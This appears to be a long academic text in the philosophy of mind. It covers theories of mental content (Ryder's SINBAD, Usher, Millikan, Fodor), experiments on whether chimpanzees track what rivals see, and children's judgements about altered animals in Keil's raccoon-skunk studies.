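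Beaks and feathers also help explain how a bird cell became tuned. But they don't explain why they keep occurring together, or why a cell that has found these two signs can then find a third. If the whole mechanism evolved because it could exploit such facts, we have a principled reason to say that the cell represents the signs' common source, though this argument is only as strong as the claim about evolution.

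The branches also need separate inputs. If two of them receive signals from the same receptor, they can match regardless of what is happening outside. Favorov and Kursun (2025) make a similar point about a newer model in *Feedforward extraction of behaviorally significant information by neocortical columns*. Two sets of inputs that share nerve cells along the way will have information in common for that reason alone. The cortex therefore needs to compare inputs from different parts of the sense organ, or a cell might tune to a feature of the animal's own wiring.

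### Dogs, elms and Twin Earth

Ryder explains error using a cell that is gradually tuning to cats. In poor conditions a dog looks like a cat and makes the cell fire. Three of the cell's five branches match and two don't, and the learning rule makes one of those two more responsive to dogs. The branches then match slightly less well when cats return, but further exposure to cats reverses the change. The dog made the cell fire and changed its connections, but it doesn't help explain why the branches now match so well. The cell therefore represents cats, and its response to the dog was a mistake.

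With a different history, the cell might have become tuned to dogs, and it would then represent dogs. If cats and dogs both still explained why its branches matched, it would represent them confusedly, as though they were one kind.

The same reasoning applies to look-alikes. On Earth, H2O explains why the branches of someone's "water" cells match, so those cells represent H2O. If that person travelled to Twin Earth, the cells would fire in response to the look-alike liquid XYZ, and their branches would match just as well. But the firing would be an error, because XYZ played no part in tuning the cells. If the traveller stayed for years, XYZ would start to help explain why the branches still matched, and the cells would presumably come to represent the two liquids as if they were one.

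The history of someone's internal model can also determine what they are thinking about when their knowledge is not enough to do so. In the conference paper *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, Ryder considers someone whose internal model of a tree is equally accurate about beeches and elms. If elms produced the model, its inaccuracies are false beliefs about elms.

The theory has more difficulty with kinds within kinds. Suppose that every bird a city child has seen is a pigeon. The child's signs of birds went together because the animals were all pigeons, but also because they were all birds, since pigeons inherited their beaks and feathers from earlier birds. The history of the child's cell is the same whether it represents pigeons or birds. We could ask how the cell would respond to a sparrow, but then what the cell represents would depend partly on what it is disposed to do now.

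### Usher's statistical alternative

Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, welcomes the model as an illustration of how a brain could develop detectors for kinds, but thinks that Ryder doesn't need functions to explain what a cell represents. A cell that tuned to kind K might, with different starting connections, have tuned to kind L and been just as useful for prediction. Its function of making predictions would be the same either way, so that function can't be what makes the cell represent K. Usher finds it more plausible that the cell represents K because it interacted with Ks and came to respond to them.

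He would rely instead on his statistical theory of content, which compares the probabilities of rival conditions. Brain cells are noisy, so they sometimes fire in response to the wrong thing even when nothing has malfunctioned.

Usher supports the theory with an experiment by Freedman and colleagues, in which monkeys learned to sort pictures of cats and dogs and then had to sort animals by some other feature. As he describes it, some cells in the prefrontal cortex that had responded to cats came to respond to animals with long legs. He says a theory based on history should probably imply that those cells still represent cats.

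Ryder can avoid this result, because on his theory a cell represents whatever explains its current match. Once cats no longer explain it, the cell no longer represents them. Usher anticipates this kind of reply and objects that it lets present performance determine content after all. The objection is partly fair, since performance determines which part of the history matters. But history still distinguishes an Earthling's cells from those of a counterpart on Twin Earth, even though both sets of cells perform identically.

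Usher holds that people on Twin Earth mean the same by "water" as we do, provided they can identify it as well as we can. For all we know, he says, water in Europe and America differs in some elementary particle that has no effect on its properties. It would be strange to conclude that Europeans and Americans have nothing in common in mind when they think about water. The example works well against a theory that counts every hidden difference as a difference in kind, but less well against Ryder's, because a particle that has no effect on water's properties can't be what holds them together.

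Usher and Ryder also disagree about Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Usher would credit Swampman with thoughts about water because he can identify it. On Ryder's theory, no source tuned Swampman's cells, so his thoughts aren't really about anything, although we could talk as if they were to explain what he does. Ryder reports that this implication is the main reason his colleagues don't accept teleosemantics.

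Usher calls functions redundant in Ryder's theory but overlooks their second role. With the moulding machine, history determines which aeroplane the model represents, and the machine's function determines that the model represents shape. In the cortex, history is supposed to determine whether a cell represents K or L, and function whether it represents a kind or its signs. Usher compares K only with other kinds the network has learned, which excludes candidates such as "K in good light" and "this sign or that sign" from the start. Roche and Sober's results suggest that it will be difficult to exclude all such rivals using only probabilities and causes. A theorist who considers only kinds needs a reason for doing so, and Ryder at least offers one.

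### Does the cortex learn this way?

That reason depends on biology, and Usher doubts some of the details. To match the others, a branch has to compare its own contribution with the cell's total output divided by the number of branches, and it is hard to see how a real neuron could do this, especially when branches grow or die. He also worries that the model might learn too much. People can't work out how the solar system moves just by watching the planets, so a model that could discover such complicated patterns would be a poor explanation of how people learn. He recommends testing it against the way infants learn categories.

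Later computer models make it more plausible that a single cell could learn the combinations in the example of the quarter. In *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, a model pyramidal cell learned to respond to some combinations of inputs and not others, and each connection could approximate the learning rule from local signals. *Local, calcium- and reward-based synaptic learning rule that enhances dendritic nonlinearities* describes similar learning in a model neuron from the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex. But the modellers specified the correct responses for the first cell, and the second relied on rewards, so neither learned by making its own branches match.

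In Favorov and Kursun's model of part of the visual cortex, a cell's lower branches receive signals that originate in the eye, and its upper branch receives signals from surrounding areas. The cell learns to respond to features of the signals from the eye that activity in the surrounding areas can predict. An earlier layer of cells combines the signals in complicated ways, so the cell needs only simple changes in its connections. After training on natural images, 80 per cent of the upper-layer cells behaved like the "complex" cells that physiologists find in the visual cortex and 20 per cent like "simple" cells, similar to the proportions in real cortex.

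The newer model keeps the idea that cells tune to what separate inputs have in common, but it fits awkwardly with Ryder's account of content. Each upper-layer cell carries information about all the basic predictable features in its part of the image, and each feature raises or lowers the cell's activity in a pattern unique to that cell, so no cell stands for just one feature. Learned features in artificial networks can be similarly spread across units. Ryder could say that groups of cells represent sources together, but he would have to explain how the history of each source gives content to a pattern of activity across the group.

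The semantic theory doesn't depend on every detail of the original learning rule. In his book outline *Models in the Brain*, Ryder describes SINBAD as one possible account of how the cortex builds models and says that various learning rules could implement it. The theory does require that the cortex evolved to tune to sources of correlation in some way, and Ryder accepts that conclusions about the cortex's design are still tentative.

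### Recognising the same thing again

Millikan reached a similar view without relying on a theory of the cortex. In her earlier work, having a concept of a substance meant being able to re-identify it in many different ways. A "substance" could be an individual, a kind or a stuff such as water. Bar-On's *Ruth Millikan/Beyond Concepts* summarises the version in Millikan's 2017 book, where she imagines a graph on which every object has a position according to its properties. Most of the graph would be empty, with dense clumps such as one for rabbits and another for Gothic cathedrals. An animal must be able to tell when it has encountered the same clump or individual again, or it can't apply anything it learned the last time.

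Millikan thinks the usual notion of a concept conflates two things: a "unitracker", a mechanism that interprets different signals as information about the same thing, and a "unicept", an element of thought that links that information. We might recognise a friend by their face, voice or name, but none of these determines who we are thinking about. The unicept refers to whatever its unitracker has the function of tracking. Two people can therefore think about the same thing without recognising it in the same way, and a thought about water needn't include any particular description of water.

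Ryder thinks this explains why Millikan's theory can handle kinds for people, if not for the frog. Collecting information about water is useful because what we learn from one sample usually applies to the next, and it applies because something holds water's properties together. A mechanism whose function is to collect such information is therefore connected to the kind in a way that the frog's snapping mechanism may not be.

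Ryder calls the agreement between his theory and Millikan's "surely a sign of truth", but it is weaker evidence than he suggests because both theories rely on the same account of kinds. Ryder's theory depends on a type of learning that neuroscientists might fail to find in the cortex. Millikan allows any method of tracking, including hearing a name, so her theory is harder to refute but explains less about how a brain learns to track anything.

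Millikan's theory suggests that there may be no fact yet about whether the city child is thinking of pigeons or of birds, a difference that would begin to matter when the child first saw a sparrow. Clumps can have blurred edges or lie inside larger clumps, and she accepts that it may be indeterminate which parts of a clump a name covers.

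## Whether chimpanzees track what a rival sees or only where it faces

A low-ranking chimpanzee that reaches for food in full view of a dominant one will usually lose it. Knowing what the dominant can see would help, but the chimpanzee can't sense this directly. It has to rely on cues, such as which way the dominant's body and head are turned, whether its eyes are open, and whether anything stands between it and the food. These cues can mislead, since a person in a blindfold can face a banana without seeing it.

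Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others a "theory of mind". David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have one, and researchers still disagree. Much of the argument has been about seeing, because experimenters can easily control who can see what.

### Begging from people who can't see

In 1996, Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy published a long series of experiments with seven young chimpanzees that had learned to beg from people. In each test, a chimpanzee chose between two people, only one of whom could see it. When one person faced forward and the other had her back turned, the chimpanzees begged from the one facing them. But when both faced forward, one with a blindfold over her eyes and the other with a blindfold over her mouth, they begged from either about equally often. A bucket over one person's head also made no difference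 at first. The chimpanzees seemed to be choosing by which way a person's body faced.

*Japanese Macaques' (Macaca fuscata) sensitivity to human gaze and visual perspective* notes that primates in such cooperative tasks generally use the direction of the body and face but pay little attention to the eyes. But when researchers in later studies measured spontaneous begging and calling instead, chimpanzees did distinguish people with open eyes from people with closed eyes.

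Success can be as hard to interpret as failure. *Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) describes a 1990 experiment by Povinelli's group in which one trainer, the "Knower", watched someone put food in one of four cups, while another, the "Guesser", came in afterwards. The Knower then pointed at the right cup and the Guesser at a wrong one. Two chimpanzees learned to follow the Knower. They might have been choosing whoever had been in the room, so the experimenters next kept both trainers there and put a bag over the Guesser's head. Over 30 trials the chimpanzees again preferred the Knower, but a later analysis found that they had chosen at random in the first five. A chimpanzee that understood why the Knower was worth following should have succeeded immediately, so these two had apparently learned to avoid the trainer with the bag.

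### Competing for food

Chimpanzees compete for food more than they ask for it, so Hare, Call and colleagues tested them as rivals in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000). The researchers put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of an area containing two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. The subordinates preferred the piece that the dominant could not see.

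A subordinate might have been watching which piece the dominant went for and avoiding it. To test this, the experimenters gave the subordinate a small head start in some trials, so it had to choose before they released the dominant. Hare and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees know what others can see. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment to deny conspecifics access to food* reports that some subordinates also waited until the dominant had left or turned away before taking the hidden food, and some greeted the dominant or offered it sex, apparently as a distraction.

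Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, then tested whether subordinates remember what a dominant has seen. A trainer hid food, and sometimes moved it, while the door to the dominant's cage was either open or closed. As Heyes describes the results, subordinates seemed more likely to get the food if the door had been closed when the trainer hid or moved it. They also did better against a dominant that had not watched the hiding than against one that had.

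Heyes has doubts about the method because a dominant that knows where the food is will probably reach it faster, which could discourage the subordinate regardless of what it thinks the dominant knows. Giving the subordinate a head start keeps this from affecting its first choice, but not the final count of who ate what. Povinelli's group also had trouble repeating the food-competition results. However, *Do Tonkean macaques (Macaca tonkeana) perceive what conspecifics do and do not see?* cites a second study in which subordinates preferred the hidden food.

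### A rule for every result

Penn and Povinelli (2007) think a simpler explanation is available even if the results are sound. A subordinate could follow the rule "leave food alone if a dominant has been facing it with nothing in between", which it could have learned or been born with. The same argument applies to any test in which the animal can observe cues to what a rival sees.

1. A chimpanzee can find out what a rival sees only from observable cues.
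2. A chimpanzee that attributes seeing to a rival must therefore do so on the basis of some set of cues.
3. The attribution is useful only if it leads the chimpanzee to expect something of the rival, such as that it will take the food.
4. A chimpanzee that linked the same cues directly to the same expectation would make the same choice.
5. So the choice can't show that the chimpanzee attributed seeing.

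Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk had already argued in *Chimpanzee minds* that chimpanzees undoubtedly form concepts of regularities in behaviour. But they argued that crediting chimpanzees with concepts of mental states as well doesn't make our explanations more powerful or simpler.

The argument also applies to people, who learn what others see from cues. Similarly, someone following a rule to pour out sour-smelling milk would throw out as much of it as someone acting on a belief about bacteria. Researchers who look for a representation of truth inside language models face the same difficulty. So the argument can't show that chimpanzees lack a representation of seeing unless it shows the same about people. It does show that passing one test is compatible with either explanation.

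The fourth step also assumes that the animal has the right rule available. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see – or only where they look?*, object that behaviour rules seem ad hoc when each covers only some of the results, and that there is rarely concrete evidence that the animals had the experience needed to learn these rules. It is fair to ask for such evidence, but an inborn rule would not require that experience, and it is equally hard to trace how a chimpanzee acquired a concept of seeing.

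### Twenty links or nine

To decide between the explanations, the psychologist Andrew Whiten suggested in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?* that an animal reads minds when it uses an "intervening variable", a single internal state that many different cues can produce and that can influence many different responses.

Suppose a chimpanzee uses five cues to what a rival can see: the direction of the rival's body, the direction of its head, whether its eyes are open, whether its path to the food is clear, and whether it was present when someone hid the food. Suppose the chimpanzee also has four responses: steal, hide, beg and follow the rival's gaze. If it has a separate rule for each pair of cue and response, it needs 5 × 4 = 20 links. If all the cues feed one state, and that state feeds all the responses, it needs only 5 + 4 = 9.

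Whether an intervening variable needs fewer links than separate rules depends on the number of cues and responses. With two cues and two responses, both need four links. With five cues and one response, separate rules need five links and an intervening variable needs six. The intervening variable is therefore the simpler explanation only if the same animal uses what it knows in several ways. An experiment that measures only which piece of food a chimpanzee takes can't establish this.

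The two arrangements would also lead to different patterns of learning. Suppose the chimpanzee discovers that a new type of screen blocks a rival's view. If it uses separate rules, it has to learn four new links, one each for stealing, hiding, begging and gaze-following, but if it uses an intervening variable, it needs only one, and all four responses should then change together. A state with such varied uses would also be a good candidate for one of Sterelny's decoupled representations.

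But the intervening variable could stand for "facing this way with nothing in between" rather than for seeing, and it would still need only nine links. Sceptics can accept such a variable. Andrews (2005) points out that Povinelli and Vonk agree that chimpanzees use abstract categories to decide how to respond. A commentator in the *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"* similarly objects that an animal can use cues from behaviour and the situation to track an intervening variable in Whiten's sense. Counting links can support the claim that one state lies behind several responses, but it doesn't show what that state represents.

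### Goggles, masks and boxes

In 1998 Heyes proposed an experiment to distinguish between these two explanations, and Povinelli and Vonk later refined it. A chimpanzee first tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look the same from outside except for the colour of their rims. It can see through one pair but not the other. It can then beg from either of two people, each wearing one of the pairs. The chimpanzee has never watched anyone else wear the goggles, so it can't have learned how people behave in them. If it begs from the person who can see, it must be using its own experience of the goggles to work out that the person can see.

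When Povinelli's group tried a version with buckets that had opaque or see-through visors, the chimpanzees failed. Human infants succeeded at 18 months in a similar experiment by Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks. The infants first learned whether they could see through a blindfold. Those who could see through it then followed an adult wearer's gaze more often than those who could not.

*The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) adapted the infant study for 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda, using masks shaped like hand mirrors. Some masks were opaque, and others had a fly screen that was see-through close up. Each chimpanzee spent eight minutes looking at toys and fruit with one type of mask in the way. The experimenter then held a mask in front of her own face and turned towards one of two cameras with a colourful toy beneath it. The chimpanzees looked at that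 camera in about 60 per cent of trials and at the other in about 33 per cent, whichever type of mask they had experienced.

In the second experiment, the chimpanzee had to steal food from the experimenter. She sat between two boxes of food, and the chimpanzee could reach into either through a door on its own side. If she could see its hand, she pulled the food away. One box had an opaque lid and the other had a fly-screen lid. When the lids were open, the chimpanzee could see a peanut through the screen but not through the opaque lid. When they were closed, both looked opaque to the chimpanzee, but the experimenter could still see through the screen. She kept her body centred and looked down between the boxes to avoid giving hints.

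The 18 chimpanzees that completed the training chose the opaque box in about 56 per cent of trials. The preference was statistically significant but small, at one or two more correct choices in 24 trials than expected by chance. They did no better when the second lid was transparent, which should have made the problem easier. Their choices didn't improve between sessions, which is some evidence that they weren't just learning which lid led to a reward.

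When the experimenter left the room, the chimpanzees chose the opaque box about half the time. But the alternative in this control was the transparent lid, not the screen, so the chimpanzees may still have preferred the opaque lid to the screen for some unrelated reason.

### Watching a film about a false belief

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test* (2019), used a similar idea but measured where apes looked. They tested 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans. Each ape watched an experimenter move objects behind a white cloth barrier for about five minutes, with a short reminder on the day of the test. The barrier was opaque for 23 apes, while the other 24 had a mesh one that looked the same from a distance but was see-through up close.

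All the apes then watched the same film, in which an ape-like character called Kong hid an object in one of two boxes while a man watched. The man went behind the barrier, and Kong moved the object to the other box, then took it away. The man came back and reached between the boxes for six seconds. If the barrier had blocked his view, he should still believe the object was in the first box, where he last saw it.

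The experimenters scored each ape's looking as (T − D) / (T + D), where T is the time it spent looking at the first box and D is the time it spent looking at the second. A score of zero means equal time on each. The apes with experience of the opaque barrier looked longer at the first box than chance would predict, while the others showed no clear preference. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.033). When the experimenters left out apes from the opaque group that had seen the same plot in an earlier study, the remaining 11 had an average score of 0.52, or about 76 per cent of their time looking at the two boxes spent on the first.

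The result is tentative. Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during the six seconds, and the two groups did not differ in which box they looked at first. The experimenters excluded an earlier trial that some of the apes had done with a black barrier, because the barrier frightened one chimpanzee and its see-through version was harder to see through. Most attempts to repeat this version of the film test in people have failed. Kano and colleagues answer that their result agrees with their earlier one in apes. They also found no difference between the groups in attention to the barrier or to the object as it moved, so the opaque group hadn't simply missed part of the film.

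### What a defender of rules can still say

Both positive results, if we accept them, exclude the simplest behaviour rule. Apes in the two groups watched the same film but expected different things of the man in it. A rule about how people behave behind white barriers couldn't have produced the difference, because the apes had never seen anyone behave behind one.

A defender of the rule-based explanation can still revise the rule. Perhaps the ape learns whether a barrier blocks a straight line between eyes and objects, and already knows that people look for things where they last had a clear line to them. Kano and colleagues and Karg and colleagues both acknowledge this possibility. Karg's group adds that in the box test the ape would have to imagine the screen from the experimenter's side, because from its own side the line looked blocked. Applying a rule about lines would then require a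 demanding step that already resembles taking another's perspective.

In a comment on Heyes's proposal, the psychologist Gergely Csibra argued that passing the goggles test would still not show that an ape has a mental concept of seeing. Such a concept, he argued, must refer to a relation through which a mind comes to know about an object. An ape might think of its own seeing only as having a clear line to something. It would then apply that idea to others and pass the test without thinking about minds.

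Csibra's objection concerns what the ape understands rather than what its internal state represents. On Millikan's theory, for example, a frog can represent food without understanding nutrition. A subordinate chimpanzee steals successfully only if the dominant does not see it, and a clear line between it and a dominant that is blind or asleep does no harm. A theory that bases content on the condition for success could likewise say that the subordinate's state is about seeing, even if the animal has no idea that seeing is mental. Neander would be more likely to ask which cues the mechanism has the function of responding to.

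Experiments can sometimes separate seeing from having a straight line of sight, since a person facing a mirror can see someone behind them. Kano and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Robert Lurz and others, in which chimpanzees gestured to people in mirrors, as evidence against the line-of-sight explanation. A 2016 experiment by Thomas Bugnyar and colleagues tested ravens without a rival in view. Ravens that had learned to look through a peephole guarded their hidden food when they heard other ravens and the peephole was open, but not when it was closed. A rule about which way a rival is facing can't explain this, because the ravens couldn't see a rival.

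Other experiments show limits on what apes can transfer. In *Differing views*, chimpanzees chose between two sticks of food that were the same size, one of which looked longer to a competitor. Both the chimpanzee and the competitor could see both sticks, so the chimpanzee had to work out how they looked from the other side. At first the chimpanzees seemed to succeed, but the stick that looked longer to the competitor was also the one they preferred themselves. Once the experimenters removed that preference, the chimpanzees did not take the competitor's view into account, while six-year-old children did. These results are more consistent with chimpanzees tracking whether a rival has access to something than with their knowing how it looks to the rival.

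Two other studies also had negative results. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* found no sign that chimpanzees used what they had seen of animated competitors' preferences, though the training may have been inadequate. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* reports that dogs failed a barrier test based on their own experience.

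A defender of the proxy account can always describe a proxy that fits the tests done so far, because any test has to give the animal a cue it can detect. But new kinds of test make the proxy more complicated. A rule about faces has to become a rule about unobstructed lines, then about lines through materials the ape has itself looked through, and then about lines that bend at mirrors. If the proxy ends up including everything that affects what a rival can see and nothing else, it is no longer a serious alternative to seeing as an account of what the ape tracks, though Csibra's question about minds would remain.

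Experiments have not yet shown that a single state guides several of a chimpanzee's responses to what others see. Of the 18 chimpanzees in Karg's box test, 17 had also done the mask test, and these largely identical groups seemed to use their own experience when stealing but not when following someone's gaze. If one state fed both responses, as Whiten proposes, both should have changed. Karg and colleagues suggest that gaze-following is too quick and automatic to depend on such reasoning. An experiment could check this by letting chimpanzees look through one new barrier and then measuring several slower responses, such as where they steal, where they hide food and whom they beg from.

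## Children and the animal in disguise

Experimenters can tell children, unlike chimpanzees, how an animal came to look the way it does. The American psychologist Frank Keil used this to find out what children think makes an animal a raccoon or a skunk. In a study he published in 1989, children heard about a raccoon that doctors had altered to look and smell like a skunk, and then said which of the two it was.

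People can't directly sense that an animal is a raccoon, because that depends on its ancestry and biology, so they go by the ringed tail and the black mask. In Keil's story, the animal looks and smells like a skunk, and the only evidence that it is still a raccoon is what the child knows about its past.

### Raccoons, skunks and tyres

Keil worked with children from about five to ten years old. Each child saw a picture of a natural thing or an artefact, heard how someone had changed it, and saw a picture of the result. An interviewer then asked what the thing was now and challenged the child's answer. JoVE, which publishes filmed demonstrations of experiments, gives the example of a tyre that becomes a shoe.

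In *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, Asplin (1998) repeated the study with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults. In Asplin's version of the raccoon story, the doctors shave off some of the fur and use it to make the tail fluffy. They dye the animal black, bleach a white stripe down its back and put a sac of "super smelly odor" inside it. An answer scored 1 if the participant thought the thing had changed kind, 2 if unsure, and 3 if they thought it was still the original kind. The table gives Asplin's average scores for familiar animals and plants, along with the averages Asplin estimated from Keil's graphs.

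| Group | Living things | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Keil, average age 5 years 8 months | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| Keil, average age 7 years 6 months | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Keil, average age 9 years 9 months | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Asplin, seven-year-olds | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Asplin, ten-year-olds | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| Asplin, adults | 1.78 | 1.00 |

The youngest children Keil tested tended to think that the raccoon had become a skunk, while the oldest nearly always said that it was still a raccoon. Children of all ages thought that the artefacts had changed. This is reasonable, because a tyre made into a shoe does a shoe's job, whatever it was before. Rhodes and Gelman likewise found, in a study of 435 people aged 5 to 18, that young children and adults regard animal categories as natural and artefact categories as more a matter of convention.

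Asplin found the same divergence with age but much lower scores. If nobody had been unsure, the adults' average of 1.78 would mean that they judged the animal to be still its original kind only 39 per cent of the time. This fits badly with the usual summary of Keil's work. Kelemen and Carey (2007), for example, report that adults don't judge an animal to be a skunk if plastic surgery gave it its skunk-like features, even if it sprays its enemies.

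The interviews may explain the difference. Asplin's interviewers followed a fixed script, whereas Keil's pressed the children on their answers and often told them what kind of parents and babies the animal had. Asplin suggests that Keil's method may have made the children think harder or led them towards the expected answer.

Asplin also asked what kind of babies the altered animal would have. The adults' average rose to 2.27 and the seven-year-olds' to 1.48. Eight of the 45 participants, four of them adults, consistently said the animal had changed kind but would have babies of the original kind. They may have been using the animal's name to describe its current state, while still believing something in it had survived the operation. The question "What is it now?" is therefore an imperfect test of whether someone thinks an animal has a hidden nature.

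People answered similarly about animals they didn't know. In one story, the doctors made a hoatzin, a bird that climbs trees with its wings, look like a goose. The adults averaged 1.68 for unfamiliar living things, close to their 1.78 for familiar ones. They had no stored facts about hoatzins to rely on, so those who thought a raccoon would stay a raccoon seem to have been applying a general assumption about animals.

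### Insides and origins

Gelman and Wellman (1991) argue in *Insides and essences* that Keil's task is too hard to reveal what young children understand. The child must choose between two identities, one that fits the animal's outside and one that fits its inside. Even philosophers disagree about such cases. Keil also never changed an animal's insides while leaving its outside alone.

Their first study tested whether children can distinguish looking alike from having the same kinds of insides. Children aged three and four saw sets of three items, such as a pig, a piggy bank and a cow, and said which of the other two looked most like the pig and which had the same kinds of insides as it. On average, the four-year-olds matched by category in 4.17 of 6 sets when asked about insides and 1.37 when asked about looks. The three-year-olds did so in 3.61 and 2.65. The three-year-olds were as likely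 to say that the pig looked like the cow as to say that it had the same insides as the piggy bank, so their errors did not come mainly from being misled by appearances.

In the second study, 31 four- and five-year-olds considered whether a dog would still be a dog if someone took out its blood and bones, if someone took off its fur, or if it stood up. They answered similar questions about other things whose insides matter, including an egg, a book and a car. The children said the thing would no longer be what it was in 72 per cent of cases when it lost its insides, 35 per cent when it lost its outside and 12 per cent when it merely moved. For containers such as a jar, whose contents don't matter in this way, the figure for losing the insides was 17 per cent.

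These answers count against a simple explanation of Keil's results, which is that older children follow the rule "an animal stays whatever it was at the start". A child following that rule would say that a dog without its blood and bones is still a dog. The children instead treated changes to parts they couldn't see as more important than changes to parts they could see.

In further studies, on origins, four-year-olds heard about a calf called Edith who went to live on a pig farm soon after birth and never saw another cow. They said whether she would grow up to have a straight or a curly tail, and whether she would moo or oink. Gelman and Wellman conclude from these studies that by age four children have a firm grasp of inborn potential. But the experimenter introduced Edith as a cow, so a child could have answered correctly just by recalling what cows are like.

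*Like father like son* reports four studies with stories about fathers or mothers and their offspring, and concludes that preschoolers do not understand biological inheritance. A child might expect a calf to grow into a cow without knowing that parents pass anything on to their offspring.

### A hidden nature

Psychological essentialism is the view that people take certain categories to have an underlying nature, which makes their members what they are and produces the visible signs. This is a claim about what people believe, so it could be true even if nothing has such a nature. People can believe in this nature without knowing what it is. Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony suggested that a concept can contain an "essence placeholder", a belief that there is something to be discovered. Someone might fill the placeholder with DNA or blood and bones, or leave it empty.

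The strongest evidence against this view comes from how adults use the word "water". If people thought that being H2O was what made something water, how much H2O they believed a liquid contained should predict whether they called it water. The psychologist Barbara Malt found in 1994 that it often doesn't. People thought that tea contained more H2O than swamp water, yet they call swamp water "water" and tea "tea". Where a liquid comes from and what people use it for also seem to affect what they call it. An essentialist can fairly reply that people who call a drink tea can still think it is mostly water. But this reply also makes what people call things weaker evidence for essentialism, including the answers to Keil's question, which was about what to call an animal.

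Food is a difficult case because it can be natural or manufactured, and people group it partly by use. In *To Be or Not to Be*, Girgis, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 189 children and adults whether, for example, an apple was still an apple after someone had cut or crushed it. They asked the same about processed foods, other natural things and artefacts. Participants judged food differently from everything else, and older participants also distinguished natural from processed food. Girgis and colleagues conclude that people need more than one strategy for sorting such things. A belief in hidden natures may therefore guide judgements about raccoons but have little effect on judgements about bread.

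### When a belief overrules the cues

In the raccoon story, Keil's older children stopped treating the stripe and the smell as evidence of a skunk because they knew that doctors had put them there. None of the animals in the earlier cases clearly does this. A warbler that has seen a cuckoo becomes more suspicious of an odd egg, but it still uses the egg's appearance as evidence in the usual way. A child doesn't need to have seen a false stripe before to discount this one. It is enough to believe that a stripe indicates a skunk only when the animal has it because it is a skunk.

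This also differs from perception. Knowing about the operation changes the judgement of what the animal is, but it wouldn't make the raccoon look less like a skunk, just as knowing about the Ponzo illusion doesn't make the two bars look equal.

The experiment is a dissociation test because it separates the cues from the property. But the children learned about the disguise from the story, so they never had to recognise a disguised raccoon for themselves. The experiment therefore tests what they think makes an animal a raccoon, and they might still be fooled if they saw the same animal in a garden.

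### Fodor's condition

Jerry Fodor thought that minds differ from simpler systems in that they can respond to properties no sensor detects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* gives his example, the property of being a crumpled shirt. No law of nature applies to a thing because it is a crumpled shirt, yet people notice crumpled shirts and remark on them. On Fodor's view, a system can respond selectively to such a property only by representing it.

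His theory of what makes a state represent such a property is the asymmetric dependence theory. Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, set it out with dogs as the example. Applied to skunks, it says that a concept is about skunks if it meets two conditions:

1. There is a lawlike connection between something's being a skunk and its causing thoughts that use the concept.
2. If anything else has a lawlike connection with those thoughts, that connection depends on the skunk connection, and the skunk connection doesn't depend on it.

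Suppose a camper who doesn't know about the operation sees the altered raccoon and thinks "skunk". The raccoon prompts this thought only because skunks do. If skunks stopped prompting it, an animal that merely resembled them would stop too. But if the camper learned about the operation, this raccoon would no longer prompt the thought, while real skunks still would. The raccoon's effect depends on the skunks' effect but not the reverse, so the thought is about skunks and the camper has made a mistake.

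The content "skunk-looking thing" is harder to exclude. Skunks prompt the thought through their looks and smell, so the thought's connection to skunks seems to depend on its connection to those cues. If so, the dependence is the reverse of what the theory requires, and the theory implies that the camper was right about the raccoon.

The transformation studies suggest that someone isn't committed to how a skunk looks if they would stop calling a skunk-looking animal a skunk on learning how it got its stripe. The same person would accept that a shaved, dyed skunk was still a skunk if they knew its history. Their concept of a skunk could stay connected to skunks without the usual look, and they would stop relying on the look if it turned out to have nothing to do with skunks.

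Fodor allowed the connection between a property and a thought about it to run through theories and instruments as well as the senses. A zoologist might put a hair into a machine, read off a genetic sequence and conclude that the hair came from a skunk. The property of being a skunk still causes the thought, but only through the machine and a good deal of theory. This makes the account much more flexible than one that relies on what an animal can see and smell.

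Fodor's account has trouble with things that people have never encountered, though. Scott (2001), in *The Psychological Implausibility of Naturalized Content*, points out that most North Americans know of wombats only from pictures and descriptions. A real wombat would make them think "wombat" only because pictures had already made them think it. The link between wombats and the thought therefore depends on the link between pictures and the thought, but Fodor's account requires the dependence to run the other way.

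A defender can say that the condition concerns how the connections depend on each other now, however the person acquired them. Once someone knows what a wombat is, a real one could prompt the thought even if pictures no longer did. This reply seems right for wombats but is less convincing for unicorns, since no actual animal maintains the connection. Fodor and Dretske both suggested that in some such cases the concept might be a description built from simpler concepts. Scott replies that this would bring back the definitions Fodor had argued against for years.

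### What keeps the connection in place

Fodor's conditions don't specify how a thought comes to depend on skunks in the right way. Antony (2020) explains in *Not rational, but not brutely causal either* that Fodor later proposed that people first learn a stereotype from experience, and some process in the brain then "locks" a new concept onto the kind the stereotype fits. Fodor left it to neurology to explain that process.

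Eric Margolis had offered a more psychological explanation, based on sustaining mechanisms. A sustaining mechanism is whatever keeps a concept connected to a property. Margolis described three main types for kinds such as skunks.

The first combines the typical signs of a kind (its shape, markings, sounds and movements) with the belief that something belongs to the kind only if it shares the hidden nature, or essence, of typical examples. The signs prompt the thought that something belongs to the kind, and the belief lets a person correct that thought when the signs mislead. Laurence and Margolis argue that this explains why a fake prompts the thought only because the real thing does, and not the reverse.

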